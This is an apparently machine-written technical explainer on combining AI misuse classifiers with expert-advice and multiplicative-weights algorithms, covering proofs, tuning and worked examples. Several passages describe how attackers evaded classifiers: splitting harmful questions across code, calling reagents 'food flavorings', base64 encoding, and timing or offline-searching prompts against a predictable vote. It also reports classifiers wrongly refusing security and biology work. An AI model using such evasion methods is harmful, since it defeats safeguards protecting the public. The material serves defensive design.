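# Combining misuse classifiers with expert-advice and multiplicative-weights methods

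## Misuse classifiers and the problem of learning from expert advice

A misuse classifier is a model or rule that labels a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, as harmful or harmless. Developers of large language models run these classifiers alongside the model because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not make it refuse all of them. Developers often run several classifiers, and their labels often conflict. For example, one classifier may flag a question about growing a bacterium while another passes it, and the system must still either block the question or answer it.

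Learning from expert advice, a branch of machine-learning theory, offers methods for that decision. They treat each classifier as an "expert" (the term doesn't imply skill), give it a weight, and reduce the weight when it errs. For any sequence of requests, the theory bounds the combination's errors in terms of the errors of the best single expert.

### Kinds of misuse classifier

A guard model is a language model trained to act as a misuse classifier. Anthropic builds its guard models from its own smaller language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data are synthetic, and a written list of rules guides how they are generated. In the example in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules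 permit help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A probe is much smaller than a guard model. It reads the internal activations of the AI model being protected, the numbers that model already computes as it processes text. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of them and turns it into a probability of harm, $p = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$, where $\psi$ is the vector of activations, $W$ and $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate guard model of 4 billion parameters. Despite this difference, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with human attackers, their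 probe almost matched the Haiku 4.5 guard model in attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer.

Text filters check the surface of the text, and range from a list of forbidden strings to a small model trained on known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). A developer can instead ask a general-purpose model whether a request is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared specialised products on the market with general-purpose models used this way. The table gives the share of undisguised harmful requests that four of the systems caught in three categories, and the share of harmless prompts they flagged.

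| System | Disinformation | Privacy | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lakera | 46.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 10.1% |
| NeMo (a detailed prompt around GPT-3.5) | 86.7% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4 with a simple question | 70.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.5% |

These are old models, and the percentages move in steps of about 3.3 points, which implies only about thirty prompts per category. NeMo's lead over GPT-4 on disinformation therefore comes to five prompts. The differences between systems are still far too large to be due to chance, and the ranking depends on the category and on which kind of error matters more. Mariaccia and colleagues found that LLM Guard, which looks useless here, did well on some elaborate jailbreaks, whose form it recognises. A developer who has to pick one classifier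 in advance must therefore guess what mix of requests it will receive.

### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier judges the request, and an output classifier judges the answer. Anthropic's earlier system had one of each, and attackers got past it by exploiting the separation between them. Some scattered a harmful question across harmless-looking functions in a codebase and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that a classifier could not recognize the answer as harmful without seeing the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request and checks it in batches as the model writes. Paid attackers then found serious vulnerabilities at about half the earlier rate per query, although the new figure is based on only two discoveries.

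Their production design, which they built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, combines two classifiers. A probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model. For those exchanges the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}},$$

where each $z$ is a classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability. This is already a weighted combination of experts, except that the weights are constants. The developers chose them beforehand, and no later error changes them. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a two-tier arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast topic filter picks out content related to biology and triggers a costlier classifier.

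Anthropic has since extended its use of classifiers. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists six models with safety classifiers that can decline a request before the answer starts or partway through it: Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The guide covers how to handle refusals and is not evidence that the January design still runs unchanged. Anthropic (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same chemical and biological filters as Opus 5, while the more capable Opus 5.5 has broader filters that also restrict some potentially beneficial biology research.

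### The two errors

A misuse classifier can fail by passing a harmful request (a miss) or by causing the system to block or refuse a harmless one (a false refusal). Most classifiers output a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which a request is flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-refusal rate.

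The rate of false refusals is easier to estimate than the rate of misses. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system in shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the verdicts, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes justified flags, so false refusals would be at most 0.05% of traffic. Misses produce no flags, so the team looked for them by paying people to attack the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability.

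False refusals affect some users more than others. Anthropic warns that ordinary security work can trigger its cyber classifier and that beneficial life-science work can trigger its biological one. It charges for a refused request that produced no output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, it charged for these refusals in the biological category but not in the cyber category. Security professionals who pass a verification programme can get classifiers that block less.

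Another Anthropic system shows that misses are hard to count even when a second classifier is available for comparison. Since June 2026, Claude models have rated conversations for harm directly after answering. The ratings go to reviewers and don't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude Fable 5's ratings caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. That figure doesn't include misuse that both missed.

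### The expert-advice protocol

Constant weights fit the attacks that the developer had on file when choosing them. The expert-advice protocol lets the weights follow the errors instead. There are $N$ experts and $T$ rounds, one round for each request, and a *learner*, which is the rule that combines the verdicts. Each round runs in a fixed order:

1. A request arrives, and every expert gives a verdict: 1 for misuse, 0 for harmless.
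2. The learner computes a decision, block or answer, from the verdicts and the current weights.
3. The correct label arrives.
4. The learner cuts the weight of every expert whose verdict was wrong, and carries the new weights into the next round.

The learner commits before the label is known. An expert that erred loses weight even if the combined decision was right.

*Online Learning with Experts* (Sauerwald, 2022) works through an example in which three experts predict whether a share price will rise. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, which halves after each error. In round one, experts 1 and 2 predict a rise and expert 3 predicts a fall. The price rises, so expert 3's weight drops to 1/2. In round two, only expert 2 predicts a rise. The others outvote it by 3/2 to 1, but the price rises again, and the weights become 1/2, 1 and 1/4. After ten rounds, the learner has made 5 mistakes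 and expert 2, the most accurate expert, has made 3.

Write $M$ for the learner's total mistakes and $m_i$ for those of expert $i$. The *best expert in hindsight* is the one with the fewest mistakes once all $T$ rounds are over, and its total is $m^* = \min_i m_i$. Nobody can name it while the requests are still coming in. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert on the same requests. If every mistake costs 1, that is

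$$R_T = M - m^*,$$

which comes to 2 in Sauerwald's case. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, takes the largest value this difference can reach over all permitted sequences, and counts a method as good if that worst case grows more slowly than $T$. The excess per request then shrinks towards zero as the requests accumulate. A *mistake bound* is a ceiling on $M$ itself that holds for every sequence of requests meeting the stated assumption. It usually consists of a multiple of $m^*$ plus a term that grows slowly with $N$.

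"Every sequence" includes sequences that an opponent picks, and it matters how much the opponent knows. An *oblivious adversary* fixes the whole sequence of requests in advance. An *adaptive attacker* chooses each request after seeing earlier decisions, as the people attacking Anthropic's classifiers did when they dropped the prompts that failed and developed the ones that got through. Regret is computed from the requests actually sent, even though the same attacker might have sent different ones if another expert had been making the decisions. Policy regret accounts for that difference.

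### Why the requests can be arbitrary, and what the promise leaves out

The usual statistical guarantee for a classifier is that its error rate on new data will be close to its error rate on test data, provided both sets of data come from the same source. Attackers deliberately violate this condition by finding new jailbreaks, which are useful because the test data contained nothing like them.

Expert-advice bounds contain no such condition and assign no probabilities to requests, since they compare the learner and the experts on the same requests. If every expert misclassifies a run of strange requests, the learner's mistakes $M$ and the best expert's mistakes $m^*$ rise together. If only the experts that currently hold most of the weight are wrong, the learner errs too, but those experts lose weight with each mistake. The opponent therefore cannot keep causing errors for long without producing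 requests that the best expert also gets wrong.

The losses must still lie in a bounded range because otherwise, as Hazan points out, an opponent could make the first loss so large that the learner never recovers. Scoring each prediction as 0 if correct and 1 if wrong meets this condition. The learner must also receive correct labels, which is a demanding requirement. Hazan's example of an online spam filter allows for labels that the system knows only partly or not at all, and a misuse classifier is in much the same position.

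Without the statistical condition, the guarantee is only relative to the best expert. Suppose every classifier in a set passes harmful requests written in base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits. Any weighted vote among them also passes those requests and has zero regret on them, so a system can have small regret and still be dangerous. Sauerwald allows the experts to be arbitrarily bad and correlated, and the theorem still holds because it doesn't assume that the best expert is any good.

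Regret is also measured against a single expert used from beginning to end. In the table above, a rule that used NeMo for disinformation and GPT-4 for privacy would have caught more of the harmful requests in those two categories than either system alone, but low regret against the two systems does not guarantee performance as good as that rule's. Adding the rule as another expert solves this problem. An expert can be any fixed decision rule, such as the same guard model at a stricter threshold, Anthropic's 0.55/0.45 average, or a *veto rule*, which blocks the request if any one classifier flags it.

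### A running example

For example, a system might run 8 misuse classifiers on 10,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse and 9,900 are harmless. Each request receives a correct label after the decision. If the best classifier in hindsight makes 200 mistakes, then in the notation above $N = 8$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $m^* = 200$. A combination that made 260 mistakes would have a regret of 60, or 0.6 extra mistakes per hundred requests.

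The numbers are invented, and the misuse rate is deliberately high. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's shadow deployment, 10,000 queries would produce about five flags.

The best classifier's 200 mistakes could be different mixes of misses and false refusals. With 20 misses and 180 false refusals, it catches four-fifths of the misuse and wrongly blocks about 1.8% of harmless requests, a rate many developers would find too high. With 100 misses and 100 false refusals, it catches no misuse. Both cases have the same $m^*$, so every bound stated in mistakes is the same for both. A rule that answers every request would make only 100 mistakes, all of them misses. If it were added as a ninth expert and the two errors counted equally, it would be the best expert in hindsight, and the weights would shift towards blocking nothing.

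## The deterministic weighted vote and its mistake bound

Suppose that one of the eight classifiers in the running example never errs, but nobody knows which one. The learner can then use the *halving algorithm*, which takes a plain majority vote among the experts that have made no mistakes so far and drops every expert that errs. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts voted for the wrong decision and are dropped. Of the eight experts, at most four remain after the learner's first mistake, at most two after the second, and only the perfect expert after the third, so the learner makes no more mistakes. With $N$ experts, the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, however many requests arrive.

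Real misuse classifiers make mistakes, and as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out, the halving algorithm fails once every expert has made one. The best classifier in the running example makes 200 mistakes, and the algorithm would drop it after the first. The $\log_2 N$ mistake bound also requires labels for both kinds of decision. If labels arrive for only one kind, the mistake bound in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) grows with the square root of the number of requests, even if one expert is perfect.

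### Weighted majority

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) reduces the weight of an expert that errs instead of expelling it. The method specifies how to combine the verdicts and how far to cut a weight, both of which the expert-advice protocol leaves open. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the penalty factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1.

1. To decide, add up the weights of the experts that vote to block and of those that vote to answer, and take the decision with the larger total. Either decision will do in a tie.
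2. To update, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by $\beta$.

If $\beta = 0$, a single mistake removes an expert permanently, which gives the halving algorithm. If $\beta$ is close to 1, each mistake reduces an expert's influence only slightly.

The table shows four rounds with invented verdicts and $\beta = 1/2$. The four classifiers are a guard model, a probe, a text filter and a general-purpose model used as a classifier (labeled "prompted model").

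| Round | Correct label | Weight for blocking | Weight for answering | Decision | New weights: guard, probe, filter, prompted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | misuse | guard: 1 | probe, filter, prompted model: 3 | answer (wrong) | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | harmless | filter, prompted model: 1 | guard, probe: 1.5 | answer (right) | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | misuse | guard, filter: 1.25 | probe, prompted model: 0.75 | block (right) | 1, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 | 1.625 |
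| 4 | harmless | guard: 1 | probe, filter, prompted model: 0.625 | block (wrong) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 | 1.125 |

In round 3 the classifiers split two against two, and the learner correctly follows the guard model, which has more weight because it has made no mistakes. In round 4 that weight lets the guard model outvote the other three classifiers, which are right. After four rounds the learner has made two mistakes and the guard model has made one.

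Littlestone and Warmuth's version cuts weights only in rounds where the combined decision was wrong. It does better on these four requests, because the weights from round 1 stay in place and the three correct classifiers win the vote in round 4 by 1.5 to 1. On other sequences, cutting weights every round does better. Both versions have the same mistake bound.

### Proof of the bound

The proof follows the total weight of all the experts, which starts at $N$. Call the total $W$ just before a round in which the learner errs. The learner chose the heavier side, so the experts that were wrong hold at least $W/2$. Multiplying their weights by $\beta$ removes at least $(1-\beta)W/2$ and leaves at most $\frac{1+\beta}{2}W$. With $\beta = 1/2$, each mistake by the learner therefore cuts the total to three-quarters or less. (In the table it fell from 4 to 2.5 in round 1 and from 1.625 to 1.125 in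 round 4.) In rounds where the learner is right, the total never rises. After $M$ mistakes by the learner it is at most

$$N\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^{M}.$$

Meanwhile the best expert has made $m^*$ mistakes, so its weight is $\beta^{m^*}$. One expert's weight cannot exceed the total, which gives

$$\beta^{m^*} \le N\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^{M}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $M$ produces the mistake bound:

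$$M \le \frac{m^* \ln(1/\beta) + \ln N}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

For the running example, with $N = 8$ and $m^* = 200$, the bound depends on $\beta$ as follows.

| $\beta$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on mistakes | 594 | 489 | 452 | 443 | 451 | 816 |

Raising $\beta$ reduces the bound's coefficient on the best expert's mistakes but increases its coefficient on $\ln N$, the term that accounts for not knowing which expert is best. As $\beta$ rises from $1/2$ to $0.82$, the first coefficient falls from about 2.41 to 2.10, while the second rises from about 3.5 to 10.6. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the first approaches 2 and the second grows without limit.

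The bound of 443 mistakes in 10,000 requests is a worst case, and a vote can make far fewer. In Sauerwald's ten-round share-price example, the bound is 11 mistakes, more than the number of rounds, and the learner made 5.

### The price of a larger pool

The bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm. Going from 8 experts to 80 adds about 8 mistakes to the bound at $\beta = 1/2$, while each mistake the best expert avoids lowers it by 2.41. Adding 72 rules, such as the same guard models at other thresholds, therefore improves the guarantee if the best of them makes at least four fewer mistakes than the best of the original eight. Littlestone and Warmuth recommend gathering a large pool of candidates and using the weights to favor the better ones. In practice, the expense of running every candidate on every request limits the size of the pool.

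A developer who has reason to trust one classifier more than the others can give it a larger starting weight. The $\ln N$ in the bound then becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the total starting weight to the best expert's starting weight. Suppose the guard model starts with half of the total weight and seven other classifiers share the rest equally. At $\beta = 1/2$, compared with equal starting weights, the bound falls by about 5 mistakes if the guard model turns out to be the best and rises by about 2 if another classifier does. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) gives the $i$-th expert a starting weight of $1/(i(i+1))$. These weights never add to more than 1, so the bound stays finite even with infinitely many experts.

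### Choosing the penalty factor

The best $\beta$ depends on $m^*$, so the developer needs an estimate of it in advance. Call the estimate $k$. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, give a recipe that amounts to two lines of arithmetic:

$$B = 2k + 2\sqrt{k \ln N} + \log_2 N, \qquad \beta = \frac{k}{B-k}.$$

If the best of the $N$ experts makes at most $k$ mistakes, the vote makes at most $B$. For $k = 200$ and $N = 8$, $B$ is about 444 and $\beta$ is 0.82.

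The estimate of the best classifier's mistakes can be rough. A developer who expected 50 mistakes would set $\beta$ near 0.69, and one who expected 800 would set it near 0.91. If the true number were 200, both would get a bound of about 453, compared with 443 for a correct estimate. Running the classifiers on old labelled requests and scaling the best one's mistakes to the expected traffic should usually give an estimate within a factor of four of the true number, unless the attacks have changed a lot.

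Textbooks often print a simpler bound. Sauerwald's version, with $\delta = 1-\beta$, is $2(1+\delta)m^* + 2\ln N/\delta$. Hazan finds that the best penalty is $\delta = \sqrt{\ln N/m^*}$, which is 0.10 in the running example and gives a bound of about 482 mistakes. The exact formula gives 451 for the same vote with the same $\beta$, so the difference comes entirely from approximations in the proof.

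A developer who has no usable estimate of the best expert's mistakes can start with a small guess $k$, tune $\beta$ to it, and run the vote until every expert has made more than $k$ mistakes. The developer then doubles $k$ and resets the weights, which discards what they had recorded, and runs the vote again. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) analysed this doubling trick for learners that may predict a probability, and found that it increases regret by only a small constant factor compared with knowing the best expert's loss. That factor matters at the scale of the running example. Doubling from $k = 100$ gives a bound of about 460, but doubling from $k = 1$ gives slightly over 500, which is worse than keeping $\beta = 1/2$ throughout.

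### When the best classifier changes

The weights depend on all past mistakes, so the vote can adapt too slowly when attackers change their methods. Suppose there are two classifiers, and each one's weight is multiplied by $\beta = 1/2$ whenever it makes a mistake. In the first 5,000 requests, the guard model makes 20 mistakes and the probe makes 400. By then the guard model outweighs the probe by a factor of $2^{380}$. A new kind of jailbreak then appears, and in the next 5,000 requests the guard model makes 300 mistakes and the probe makes 20. The guard model still has the larger weight throughout this second period, so the vote repeats all 300 of its mistakes.

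Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is a floor under the weights. The learner doesn't cut an expert's weight if it is already at or below a set share of the total. With a floor of 5% for each of the two classifiers, their theorem limits the vote to 78 mistakes in each half, and the learner doesn't have to be told when the change happens. The floor slows the vote's convergence on a single good expert, which is a drawback in quiet periods. That seems acceptable for a system under attack by people who look for new methods.

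### Why no deterministic rule gets below a factor of two

Better tuning can bring the factor multiplying the best expert's mistakes in the bound close to 2, but no deterministic rule can bring it below 2. The proof uses two experts, "always block" and "always allow". A deterministic learner's decision follows from the verdicts and the history, so an opponent who knows the rule can predict each decision and make the opposite label correct. The learner then errs in all $T$ rounds. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so their mistakes add up to $T$, and the better one makes at most $T/2$.

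The learner has thus made at least twice as many mistakes as the best expert, and its regret is at least $T/2$. No deterministic combination, whatever its weights, can meet Hazan's standard for a good method, which is that worst-case regret grows more slowly than $T$.

Littlestone and Warmuth show more precisely that if the better of these two constant experts makes at most $k$ mistakes, an opponent can force the learner to make $2k+1$. For larger pools, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use the lower bound $2k + \log_2 N$, which holds for some set of $N$ experts. With eight experts and $k = 200$, that is 403. Weighted majority's bound of 443 is therefore at most 40 mistakes above the best guarantee any deterministic rule could give.

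### A vote that an attacker can predict

The opponent in this proof can choose the correct label after seeing the decision, which an attacker cannot do. A request for help with a nerve agent is harmful whatever the outcome of the vote. To copy the opponent's strategy, an attacker must find a harmful request that the weighted majority allows. How hard that is depends on the classifiers and on how far rewording a request can change their verdicts.

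Someone who sends only harmful requests also cannot keep the vote making mistakes in the two-expert example. "Always block" never errs on these requests, and with $\beta = 1/2$ the vote blocks everything after at most two misses. But ordinary users unintentionally help the attacker. Each harmless request that the vote blocks cuts the weight of "always block", and 99 in 100 requests in the running example are harmless, so "always allow" soon regains the larger weight. The attacker's next harmful request then goes through. An attacker who can detect this change, for example by checking whether the system blocks harmless test requests, can time the harmful ones accordingly.

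Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker needs to see only the decision. A deterministic vote gives the same decision whenever the classifiers return the same verdicts, until the weights change, so a prompt that has succeeded once will keep succeeding until enough labels arrive to shift the majority. An attacker who has copies of the classifiers, the value of $\beta$ and the past labels can also search offline for prompts that the current weights will pass, without sending any failed attempts. Drawing the decision at random in proportion to weight removes the certainty that such prompts will pass, and roughly halves the mistake bound.

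### Binomial weights

Weighted majority multiplies the weights of mistaken experts by the same $\beta$ on every request. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues built on the halving algorithm to develop *binomial weights*, a deterministic algorithm with a better guarantee. It requires an upper bound $k$, set in advance, on the number of mistakes the best expert will make.

Consider only the rounds that the learner gets wrong, and suppose there are $q$ of them. Replace each expert by a set of copies, one for every way of reversing its verdict in at most $k$ of those rounds. Each expert has $\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{q}{i}$ copies, where $\binom{q}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ rounds out of $q$. The best expert errs at most $k$ times, so one of its copies reverses exactly its mistakes and is right in all $q$ rounds. The learner can now run the halving algorithm on the copies. Every mistake by the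 learner removes at least half of them, yet the perfect copy survives all $q$ mistakes. So $2^q$ cannot exceed the number of copies at the start, and the bound is the largest whole number $q$ for which

$$2^q \le N \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{q}{i}.$$

For eight experts and $k = 1$, the value $q = 5$ satisfies this, since $2^5 = 32$ is less than $8 \times (1+5) = 48$, but $q = 6$ fails, since $2^6 = 64$ is greater than $8 \times (1+6) = 56$. The algorithm therefore makes at most 5 mistakes.

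The learner doesn't have to list the copies, because each expert's weight is the number of its copies still in play. With eight experts and $k = 1$, every expert starts with a weight of 7. It casts 6 for its own verdict and 1 for the opposite one, in case it errs in this round. If the learner errs, each expert keeps only the weight it cast for the correct label, which is 6 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. An expert with a weight of 1 has already made its one allowed error, so it casts that 1 for its own verdict and drops to 0 if it errs in another round that the learner gets wrong. The total weight starts at 56 and at least halves with each of the learner's mistakes, so it is at most 28, 14, 7, 3 and 1 after successive mistakes. A sixth mistake would reduce it to 0, which is impossible because the best expert always has at least one copy left, so the learner makes at most five mistakes.

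The table compares the guarantees for eight experts. The weighted-majority entries are values of the formula. The number of mistakes must be a whole number, so an entry of 9.6 means at most 9 mistakes.

| Rule | $k = 1$ | $k = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority, $\beta = 1/2$ | 9.6 | 489.1 |
| Weighted majority, best $\beta$ | 7.2 | 442.9 |
| Binomial weights | 5 | 424 |
| Lower bound for any deterministic rule | 5 | 403 |

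For $k = 1$, binomial weights match the lower bound exactly, so no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than 5 mistakes. The familiar comparison of 5 with 9 slightly overstates the advantage of binomial weights, since weighted majority can guarantee 7 with its best penalty factor. For $k = 200$, binomial weights guarantee 19 fewer mistakes than well-tuned weighted majority, an improvement of about 4%, and the best possible guarantee is between 403 and 424.

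Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that for any fixed $k$ and a large enough pool, binomial weights come within one mistake of the best deterministic guarantee. Their proof requires a pool on the order of $2^{2^k}$ experts, which is beyond any real system even for $k = 10$. Under a weaker but more general result, the ratio between the algorithm's guarantee and the best possible one tends to 1 as either the number of experts or $k$ grows. The same holds for weighted majority with the best $\beta$. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) still describes the 1996 bound as nearly optimal for deterministic learners.

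The 1996 paper also shows that the $\beta$ that minimizes the upper bound on mistakes may not be the best one to use, which matters when combining only three classifiers. With three experts, weighted majority makes at most $2k+1$ mistakes for any $\beta$ above 0 and below 1/2, and no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer. A developer who used the formula for the bound to choose $\beta$ would pick a value close to 1 when $k$ is large. For $k = 200$, the formula would then guarantee at most about 431 mistakes, although a guarantee of 401 is achievable. With $\beta$ below 1/2, a classifier that has made fewer mistakes than each of the other two always outvotes them together. With a larger $\beta$, two poor classifiers can overrule the good one.

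For most systems, the stronger objection to binomial weights is that they need $k$ in advance. If the best expert makes more than $k$ mistakes, every weight can fall to zero, leaving the learner with an empty pool, as in the halving algorithm. Weighted majority with a badly chosen $\beta$ loses some of its guarantee but keeps working. Filmus and colleagues note that doubling tricks can remove the need to know $k$ but require restarts. A developer can only guess how often the best classifier will fail against attacks not yet invented, so accepting 19 more mistakes in 10,000 requests to avoid the risk of an empty pool seems worthwhile.

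## Randomising the decision and halving the bound

A learner that draws its decision at random avoids the factor of two that limits every deterministic vote, because an opponent can no longer predict the decision. *Randomised weighted majority* keeps the weights and the penalty factor $\beta$ of the deterministic method and changes only how the learner decides:

1. Divide each expert's weight by the total weight, which gives every expert a probability.
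2. Draw one expert with those probabilities and follow its verdict.
3. When the label arrives, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by $\beta$, whether or not the draw picked it.

If the experts that vote to block hold 30% of the weight, the system blocks with probability 30%. Only the drawn expert has to finish before the system acts. The other classifiers can run later, provided they finish before the system updates the weights, so a slow guard model delays only the requests for which it is drawn.

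Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended the method to any loss between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, Hedge, multiplies an expert's weight by $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss in that round. A classifier that gives a harmless request a 0.7 probability of misuse could take a loss of 0.7, and with $\beta = 1/2$ it would keep about 62% of its weight. When every loss is 0 or 1, Hedge and randomised weighted majority are the same algorithm. Many texts write the factor as $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\eta = \ln(1/\beta)$ is the *learning rate*, and a higher rate reduces the weight more for the same loss.

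### The bound on expected mistakes

Let $q_t$ be the share of the total weight held by the experts that are wrong in round $t$. The learner errs with probability $q_t$, so its expected number of mistakes, $E[M]$, is the sum of the $q_t$. The update removes a fraction $1-\beta$ of the wrong experts' weight, and the total $W_t$ changes as follows:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t\,\bigl(1-(1-\beta)q_t\bigr) \le W_t\, e^{-(1-\beta)q_t}.$$

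The rest follows the deterministic proof. The final total is at most $N e^{-(1-\beta)E[M]}$ and, if the best expert makes at most $k$ mistakes, at least $\beta^k$. Taking logarithms gives

$$E[M] \le \frac{k \ln(1/\beta) + \ln N}{1-\beta}.$$

The table compares this bound with the deterministic one for the running example, where $N = 8$ and $k = 200$.

| $\beta$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
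|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, expected mistakes | 372 | 281 | 245 | 232 | 230 | 232 | 409 |
| Deterministic vote, mistakes | 594 | 489 | 452 | 443 | 445 | 451 | 816 |

At its best $\beta$, the randomised method guarantees about 230 expected mistakes, compared with 443 for the vote.

Freund and Schapire also prove that if $n$ of the experts make at most $k$ mistakes each, $\ln N$ in the bound becomes $\ln(N/n)$, because the group's combined starting weight replaces the single expert's. If four of the eight classifiers make at most 200 mistakes each, $\ln 8$ becomes $\ln 2$, and the bound at $\beta = 0.87$ falls from 230 to about 220. Adding near-copies of a good guard model, such as the same model at neighbouring thresholds, therefore raises the bound less than the size of the pool suggests.

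### Why the factor of two disappears

When the deterministic vote errs, the wrong experts may hold barely half of the weight. The learner then suffers a full mistake, but the update removes only about $(1-\beta)/2$ of the total weight. If the learner instead draws its decision at random using the same weights, it errs with probability of about one half, and the update removes the same amount. The learner's expected loss in every round is then proportional to the weight that the wrong experts hold, so an opponent gains nothing by arranging narrow majorities.

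Drawing an expert at random can produce a mistake in rounds where the vote would be right, because the learner may pick one of the wrong experts. In the four-round example that introduced weighted majority, the vote made 2 mistakes. Drawing from the same weights gives error probabilities of 0.75, 0.40, 0.375 and 0.615, which add up to 2.14 expected mistakes. The randomised method does slightly worse on this sequence, although its worst case is better.

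The proof holds even if the opponent knows the weights, $\beta$ and all earlier draws, because Freund and Schapire's model lets the losses depend on the probabilities the learner is about to use. But the opponent must not know the current draw when choosing the request and its label. The system should therefore make a fresh draw for each request, after the request arrives, from a random number generator whose output attackers cannot predict. A system that draws one classifier each morning and uses it all day fails this condition, since an attacker can find out which classifier is in use and then face a deterministic rule. Computing the "random" number from the text of the prompt by a public formula fails for the same reason.

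### A bound from the number of rounds

Sometimes a developer can estimate the traffic but not how many mistakes the best classifier will make. In that case, a different analysis of the same algorithm bounds the regret using only $T$ and $N$.

*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) splits the regret into two parts with the help of an auxiliary quantity, the *mix loss*. In round $t$, the mix loss is the fall in the logarithm of the total weight, divided by $\eta$. Over all rounds the mix losses add up to $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln(N/W_{T+1})$, where $W_{T+1}$ is the final total weight. That total is at least $e^{-\eta k}$, so the mix losses come to at most $k + \ln N/\eta$. The other part is the *mixability gap*, the difference between the learner's expected loss and the mix loss. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities confined to an interval, limits the gap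 to $\eta/8$ per round when losses lie between 0 and 1. Together these give

$$E[M] \le k + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when they are equal, at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N/T}$, and the bound becomes

$$E[M] \le k + \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

For 8 classifiers and 10,000 requests, the best $\eta$ is about 0.041, or $\beta = 0.96$. Each of the two terms is then about 51, so the regret is at most 102. If the best expert makes 200 mistakes, the algorithm therefore makes at most 302 in expectation. Freund and Schapire's own bound, with $T$ as a crude upper limit on the best expert's mistakes, gives a regret of at most 206.

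The figure of 302 is pessimistic for this example because it uses the same regret term for every possible value of $k$. At the same learning rate, the first bound gives 256 for $k = 200$. The rounds-only analysis gives a smaller guarantee than the first one only if the best expert is wrong on roughly a quarter of requests or more, and at that error rate improving the classifiers would matter more than tuning.

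### Setting the learning rate

With an estimate $k$ of the best expert's mistakes, Freund and Schapire recommend

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln N/k}},$$

which guarantees at most $k + \sqrt{2k\ln N} + \ln N$ expected mistakes. For $k = 200$ this gives $\beta = 0.874$ and a bound of 231. A poor estimate does little damage. If the developer expects 50 mistakes or 800 and the true number is 200, the bound rises to 236 or 238.

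A learning rate that is much too high makes the learner shift too much weight after each error. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) constructs a sequence on which the learner's regret grows by an amount of order $\min(\eta, 1)$ every two rounds. In a simple version, two classifiers err in turn. After each error by the first, the learner moves weight to the second just before the second errs. With $\beta = 1/2$, the learner makes $1/6$ of a mistake more than the best expert in each pair of rounds, or 833 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds. With $\eta = 0.041$, it makes about 51 extra mistakes on the same sequence.

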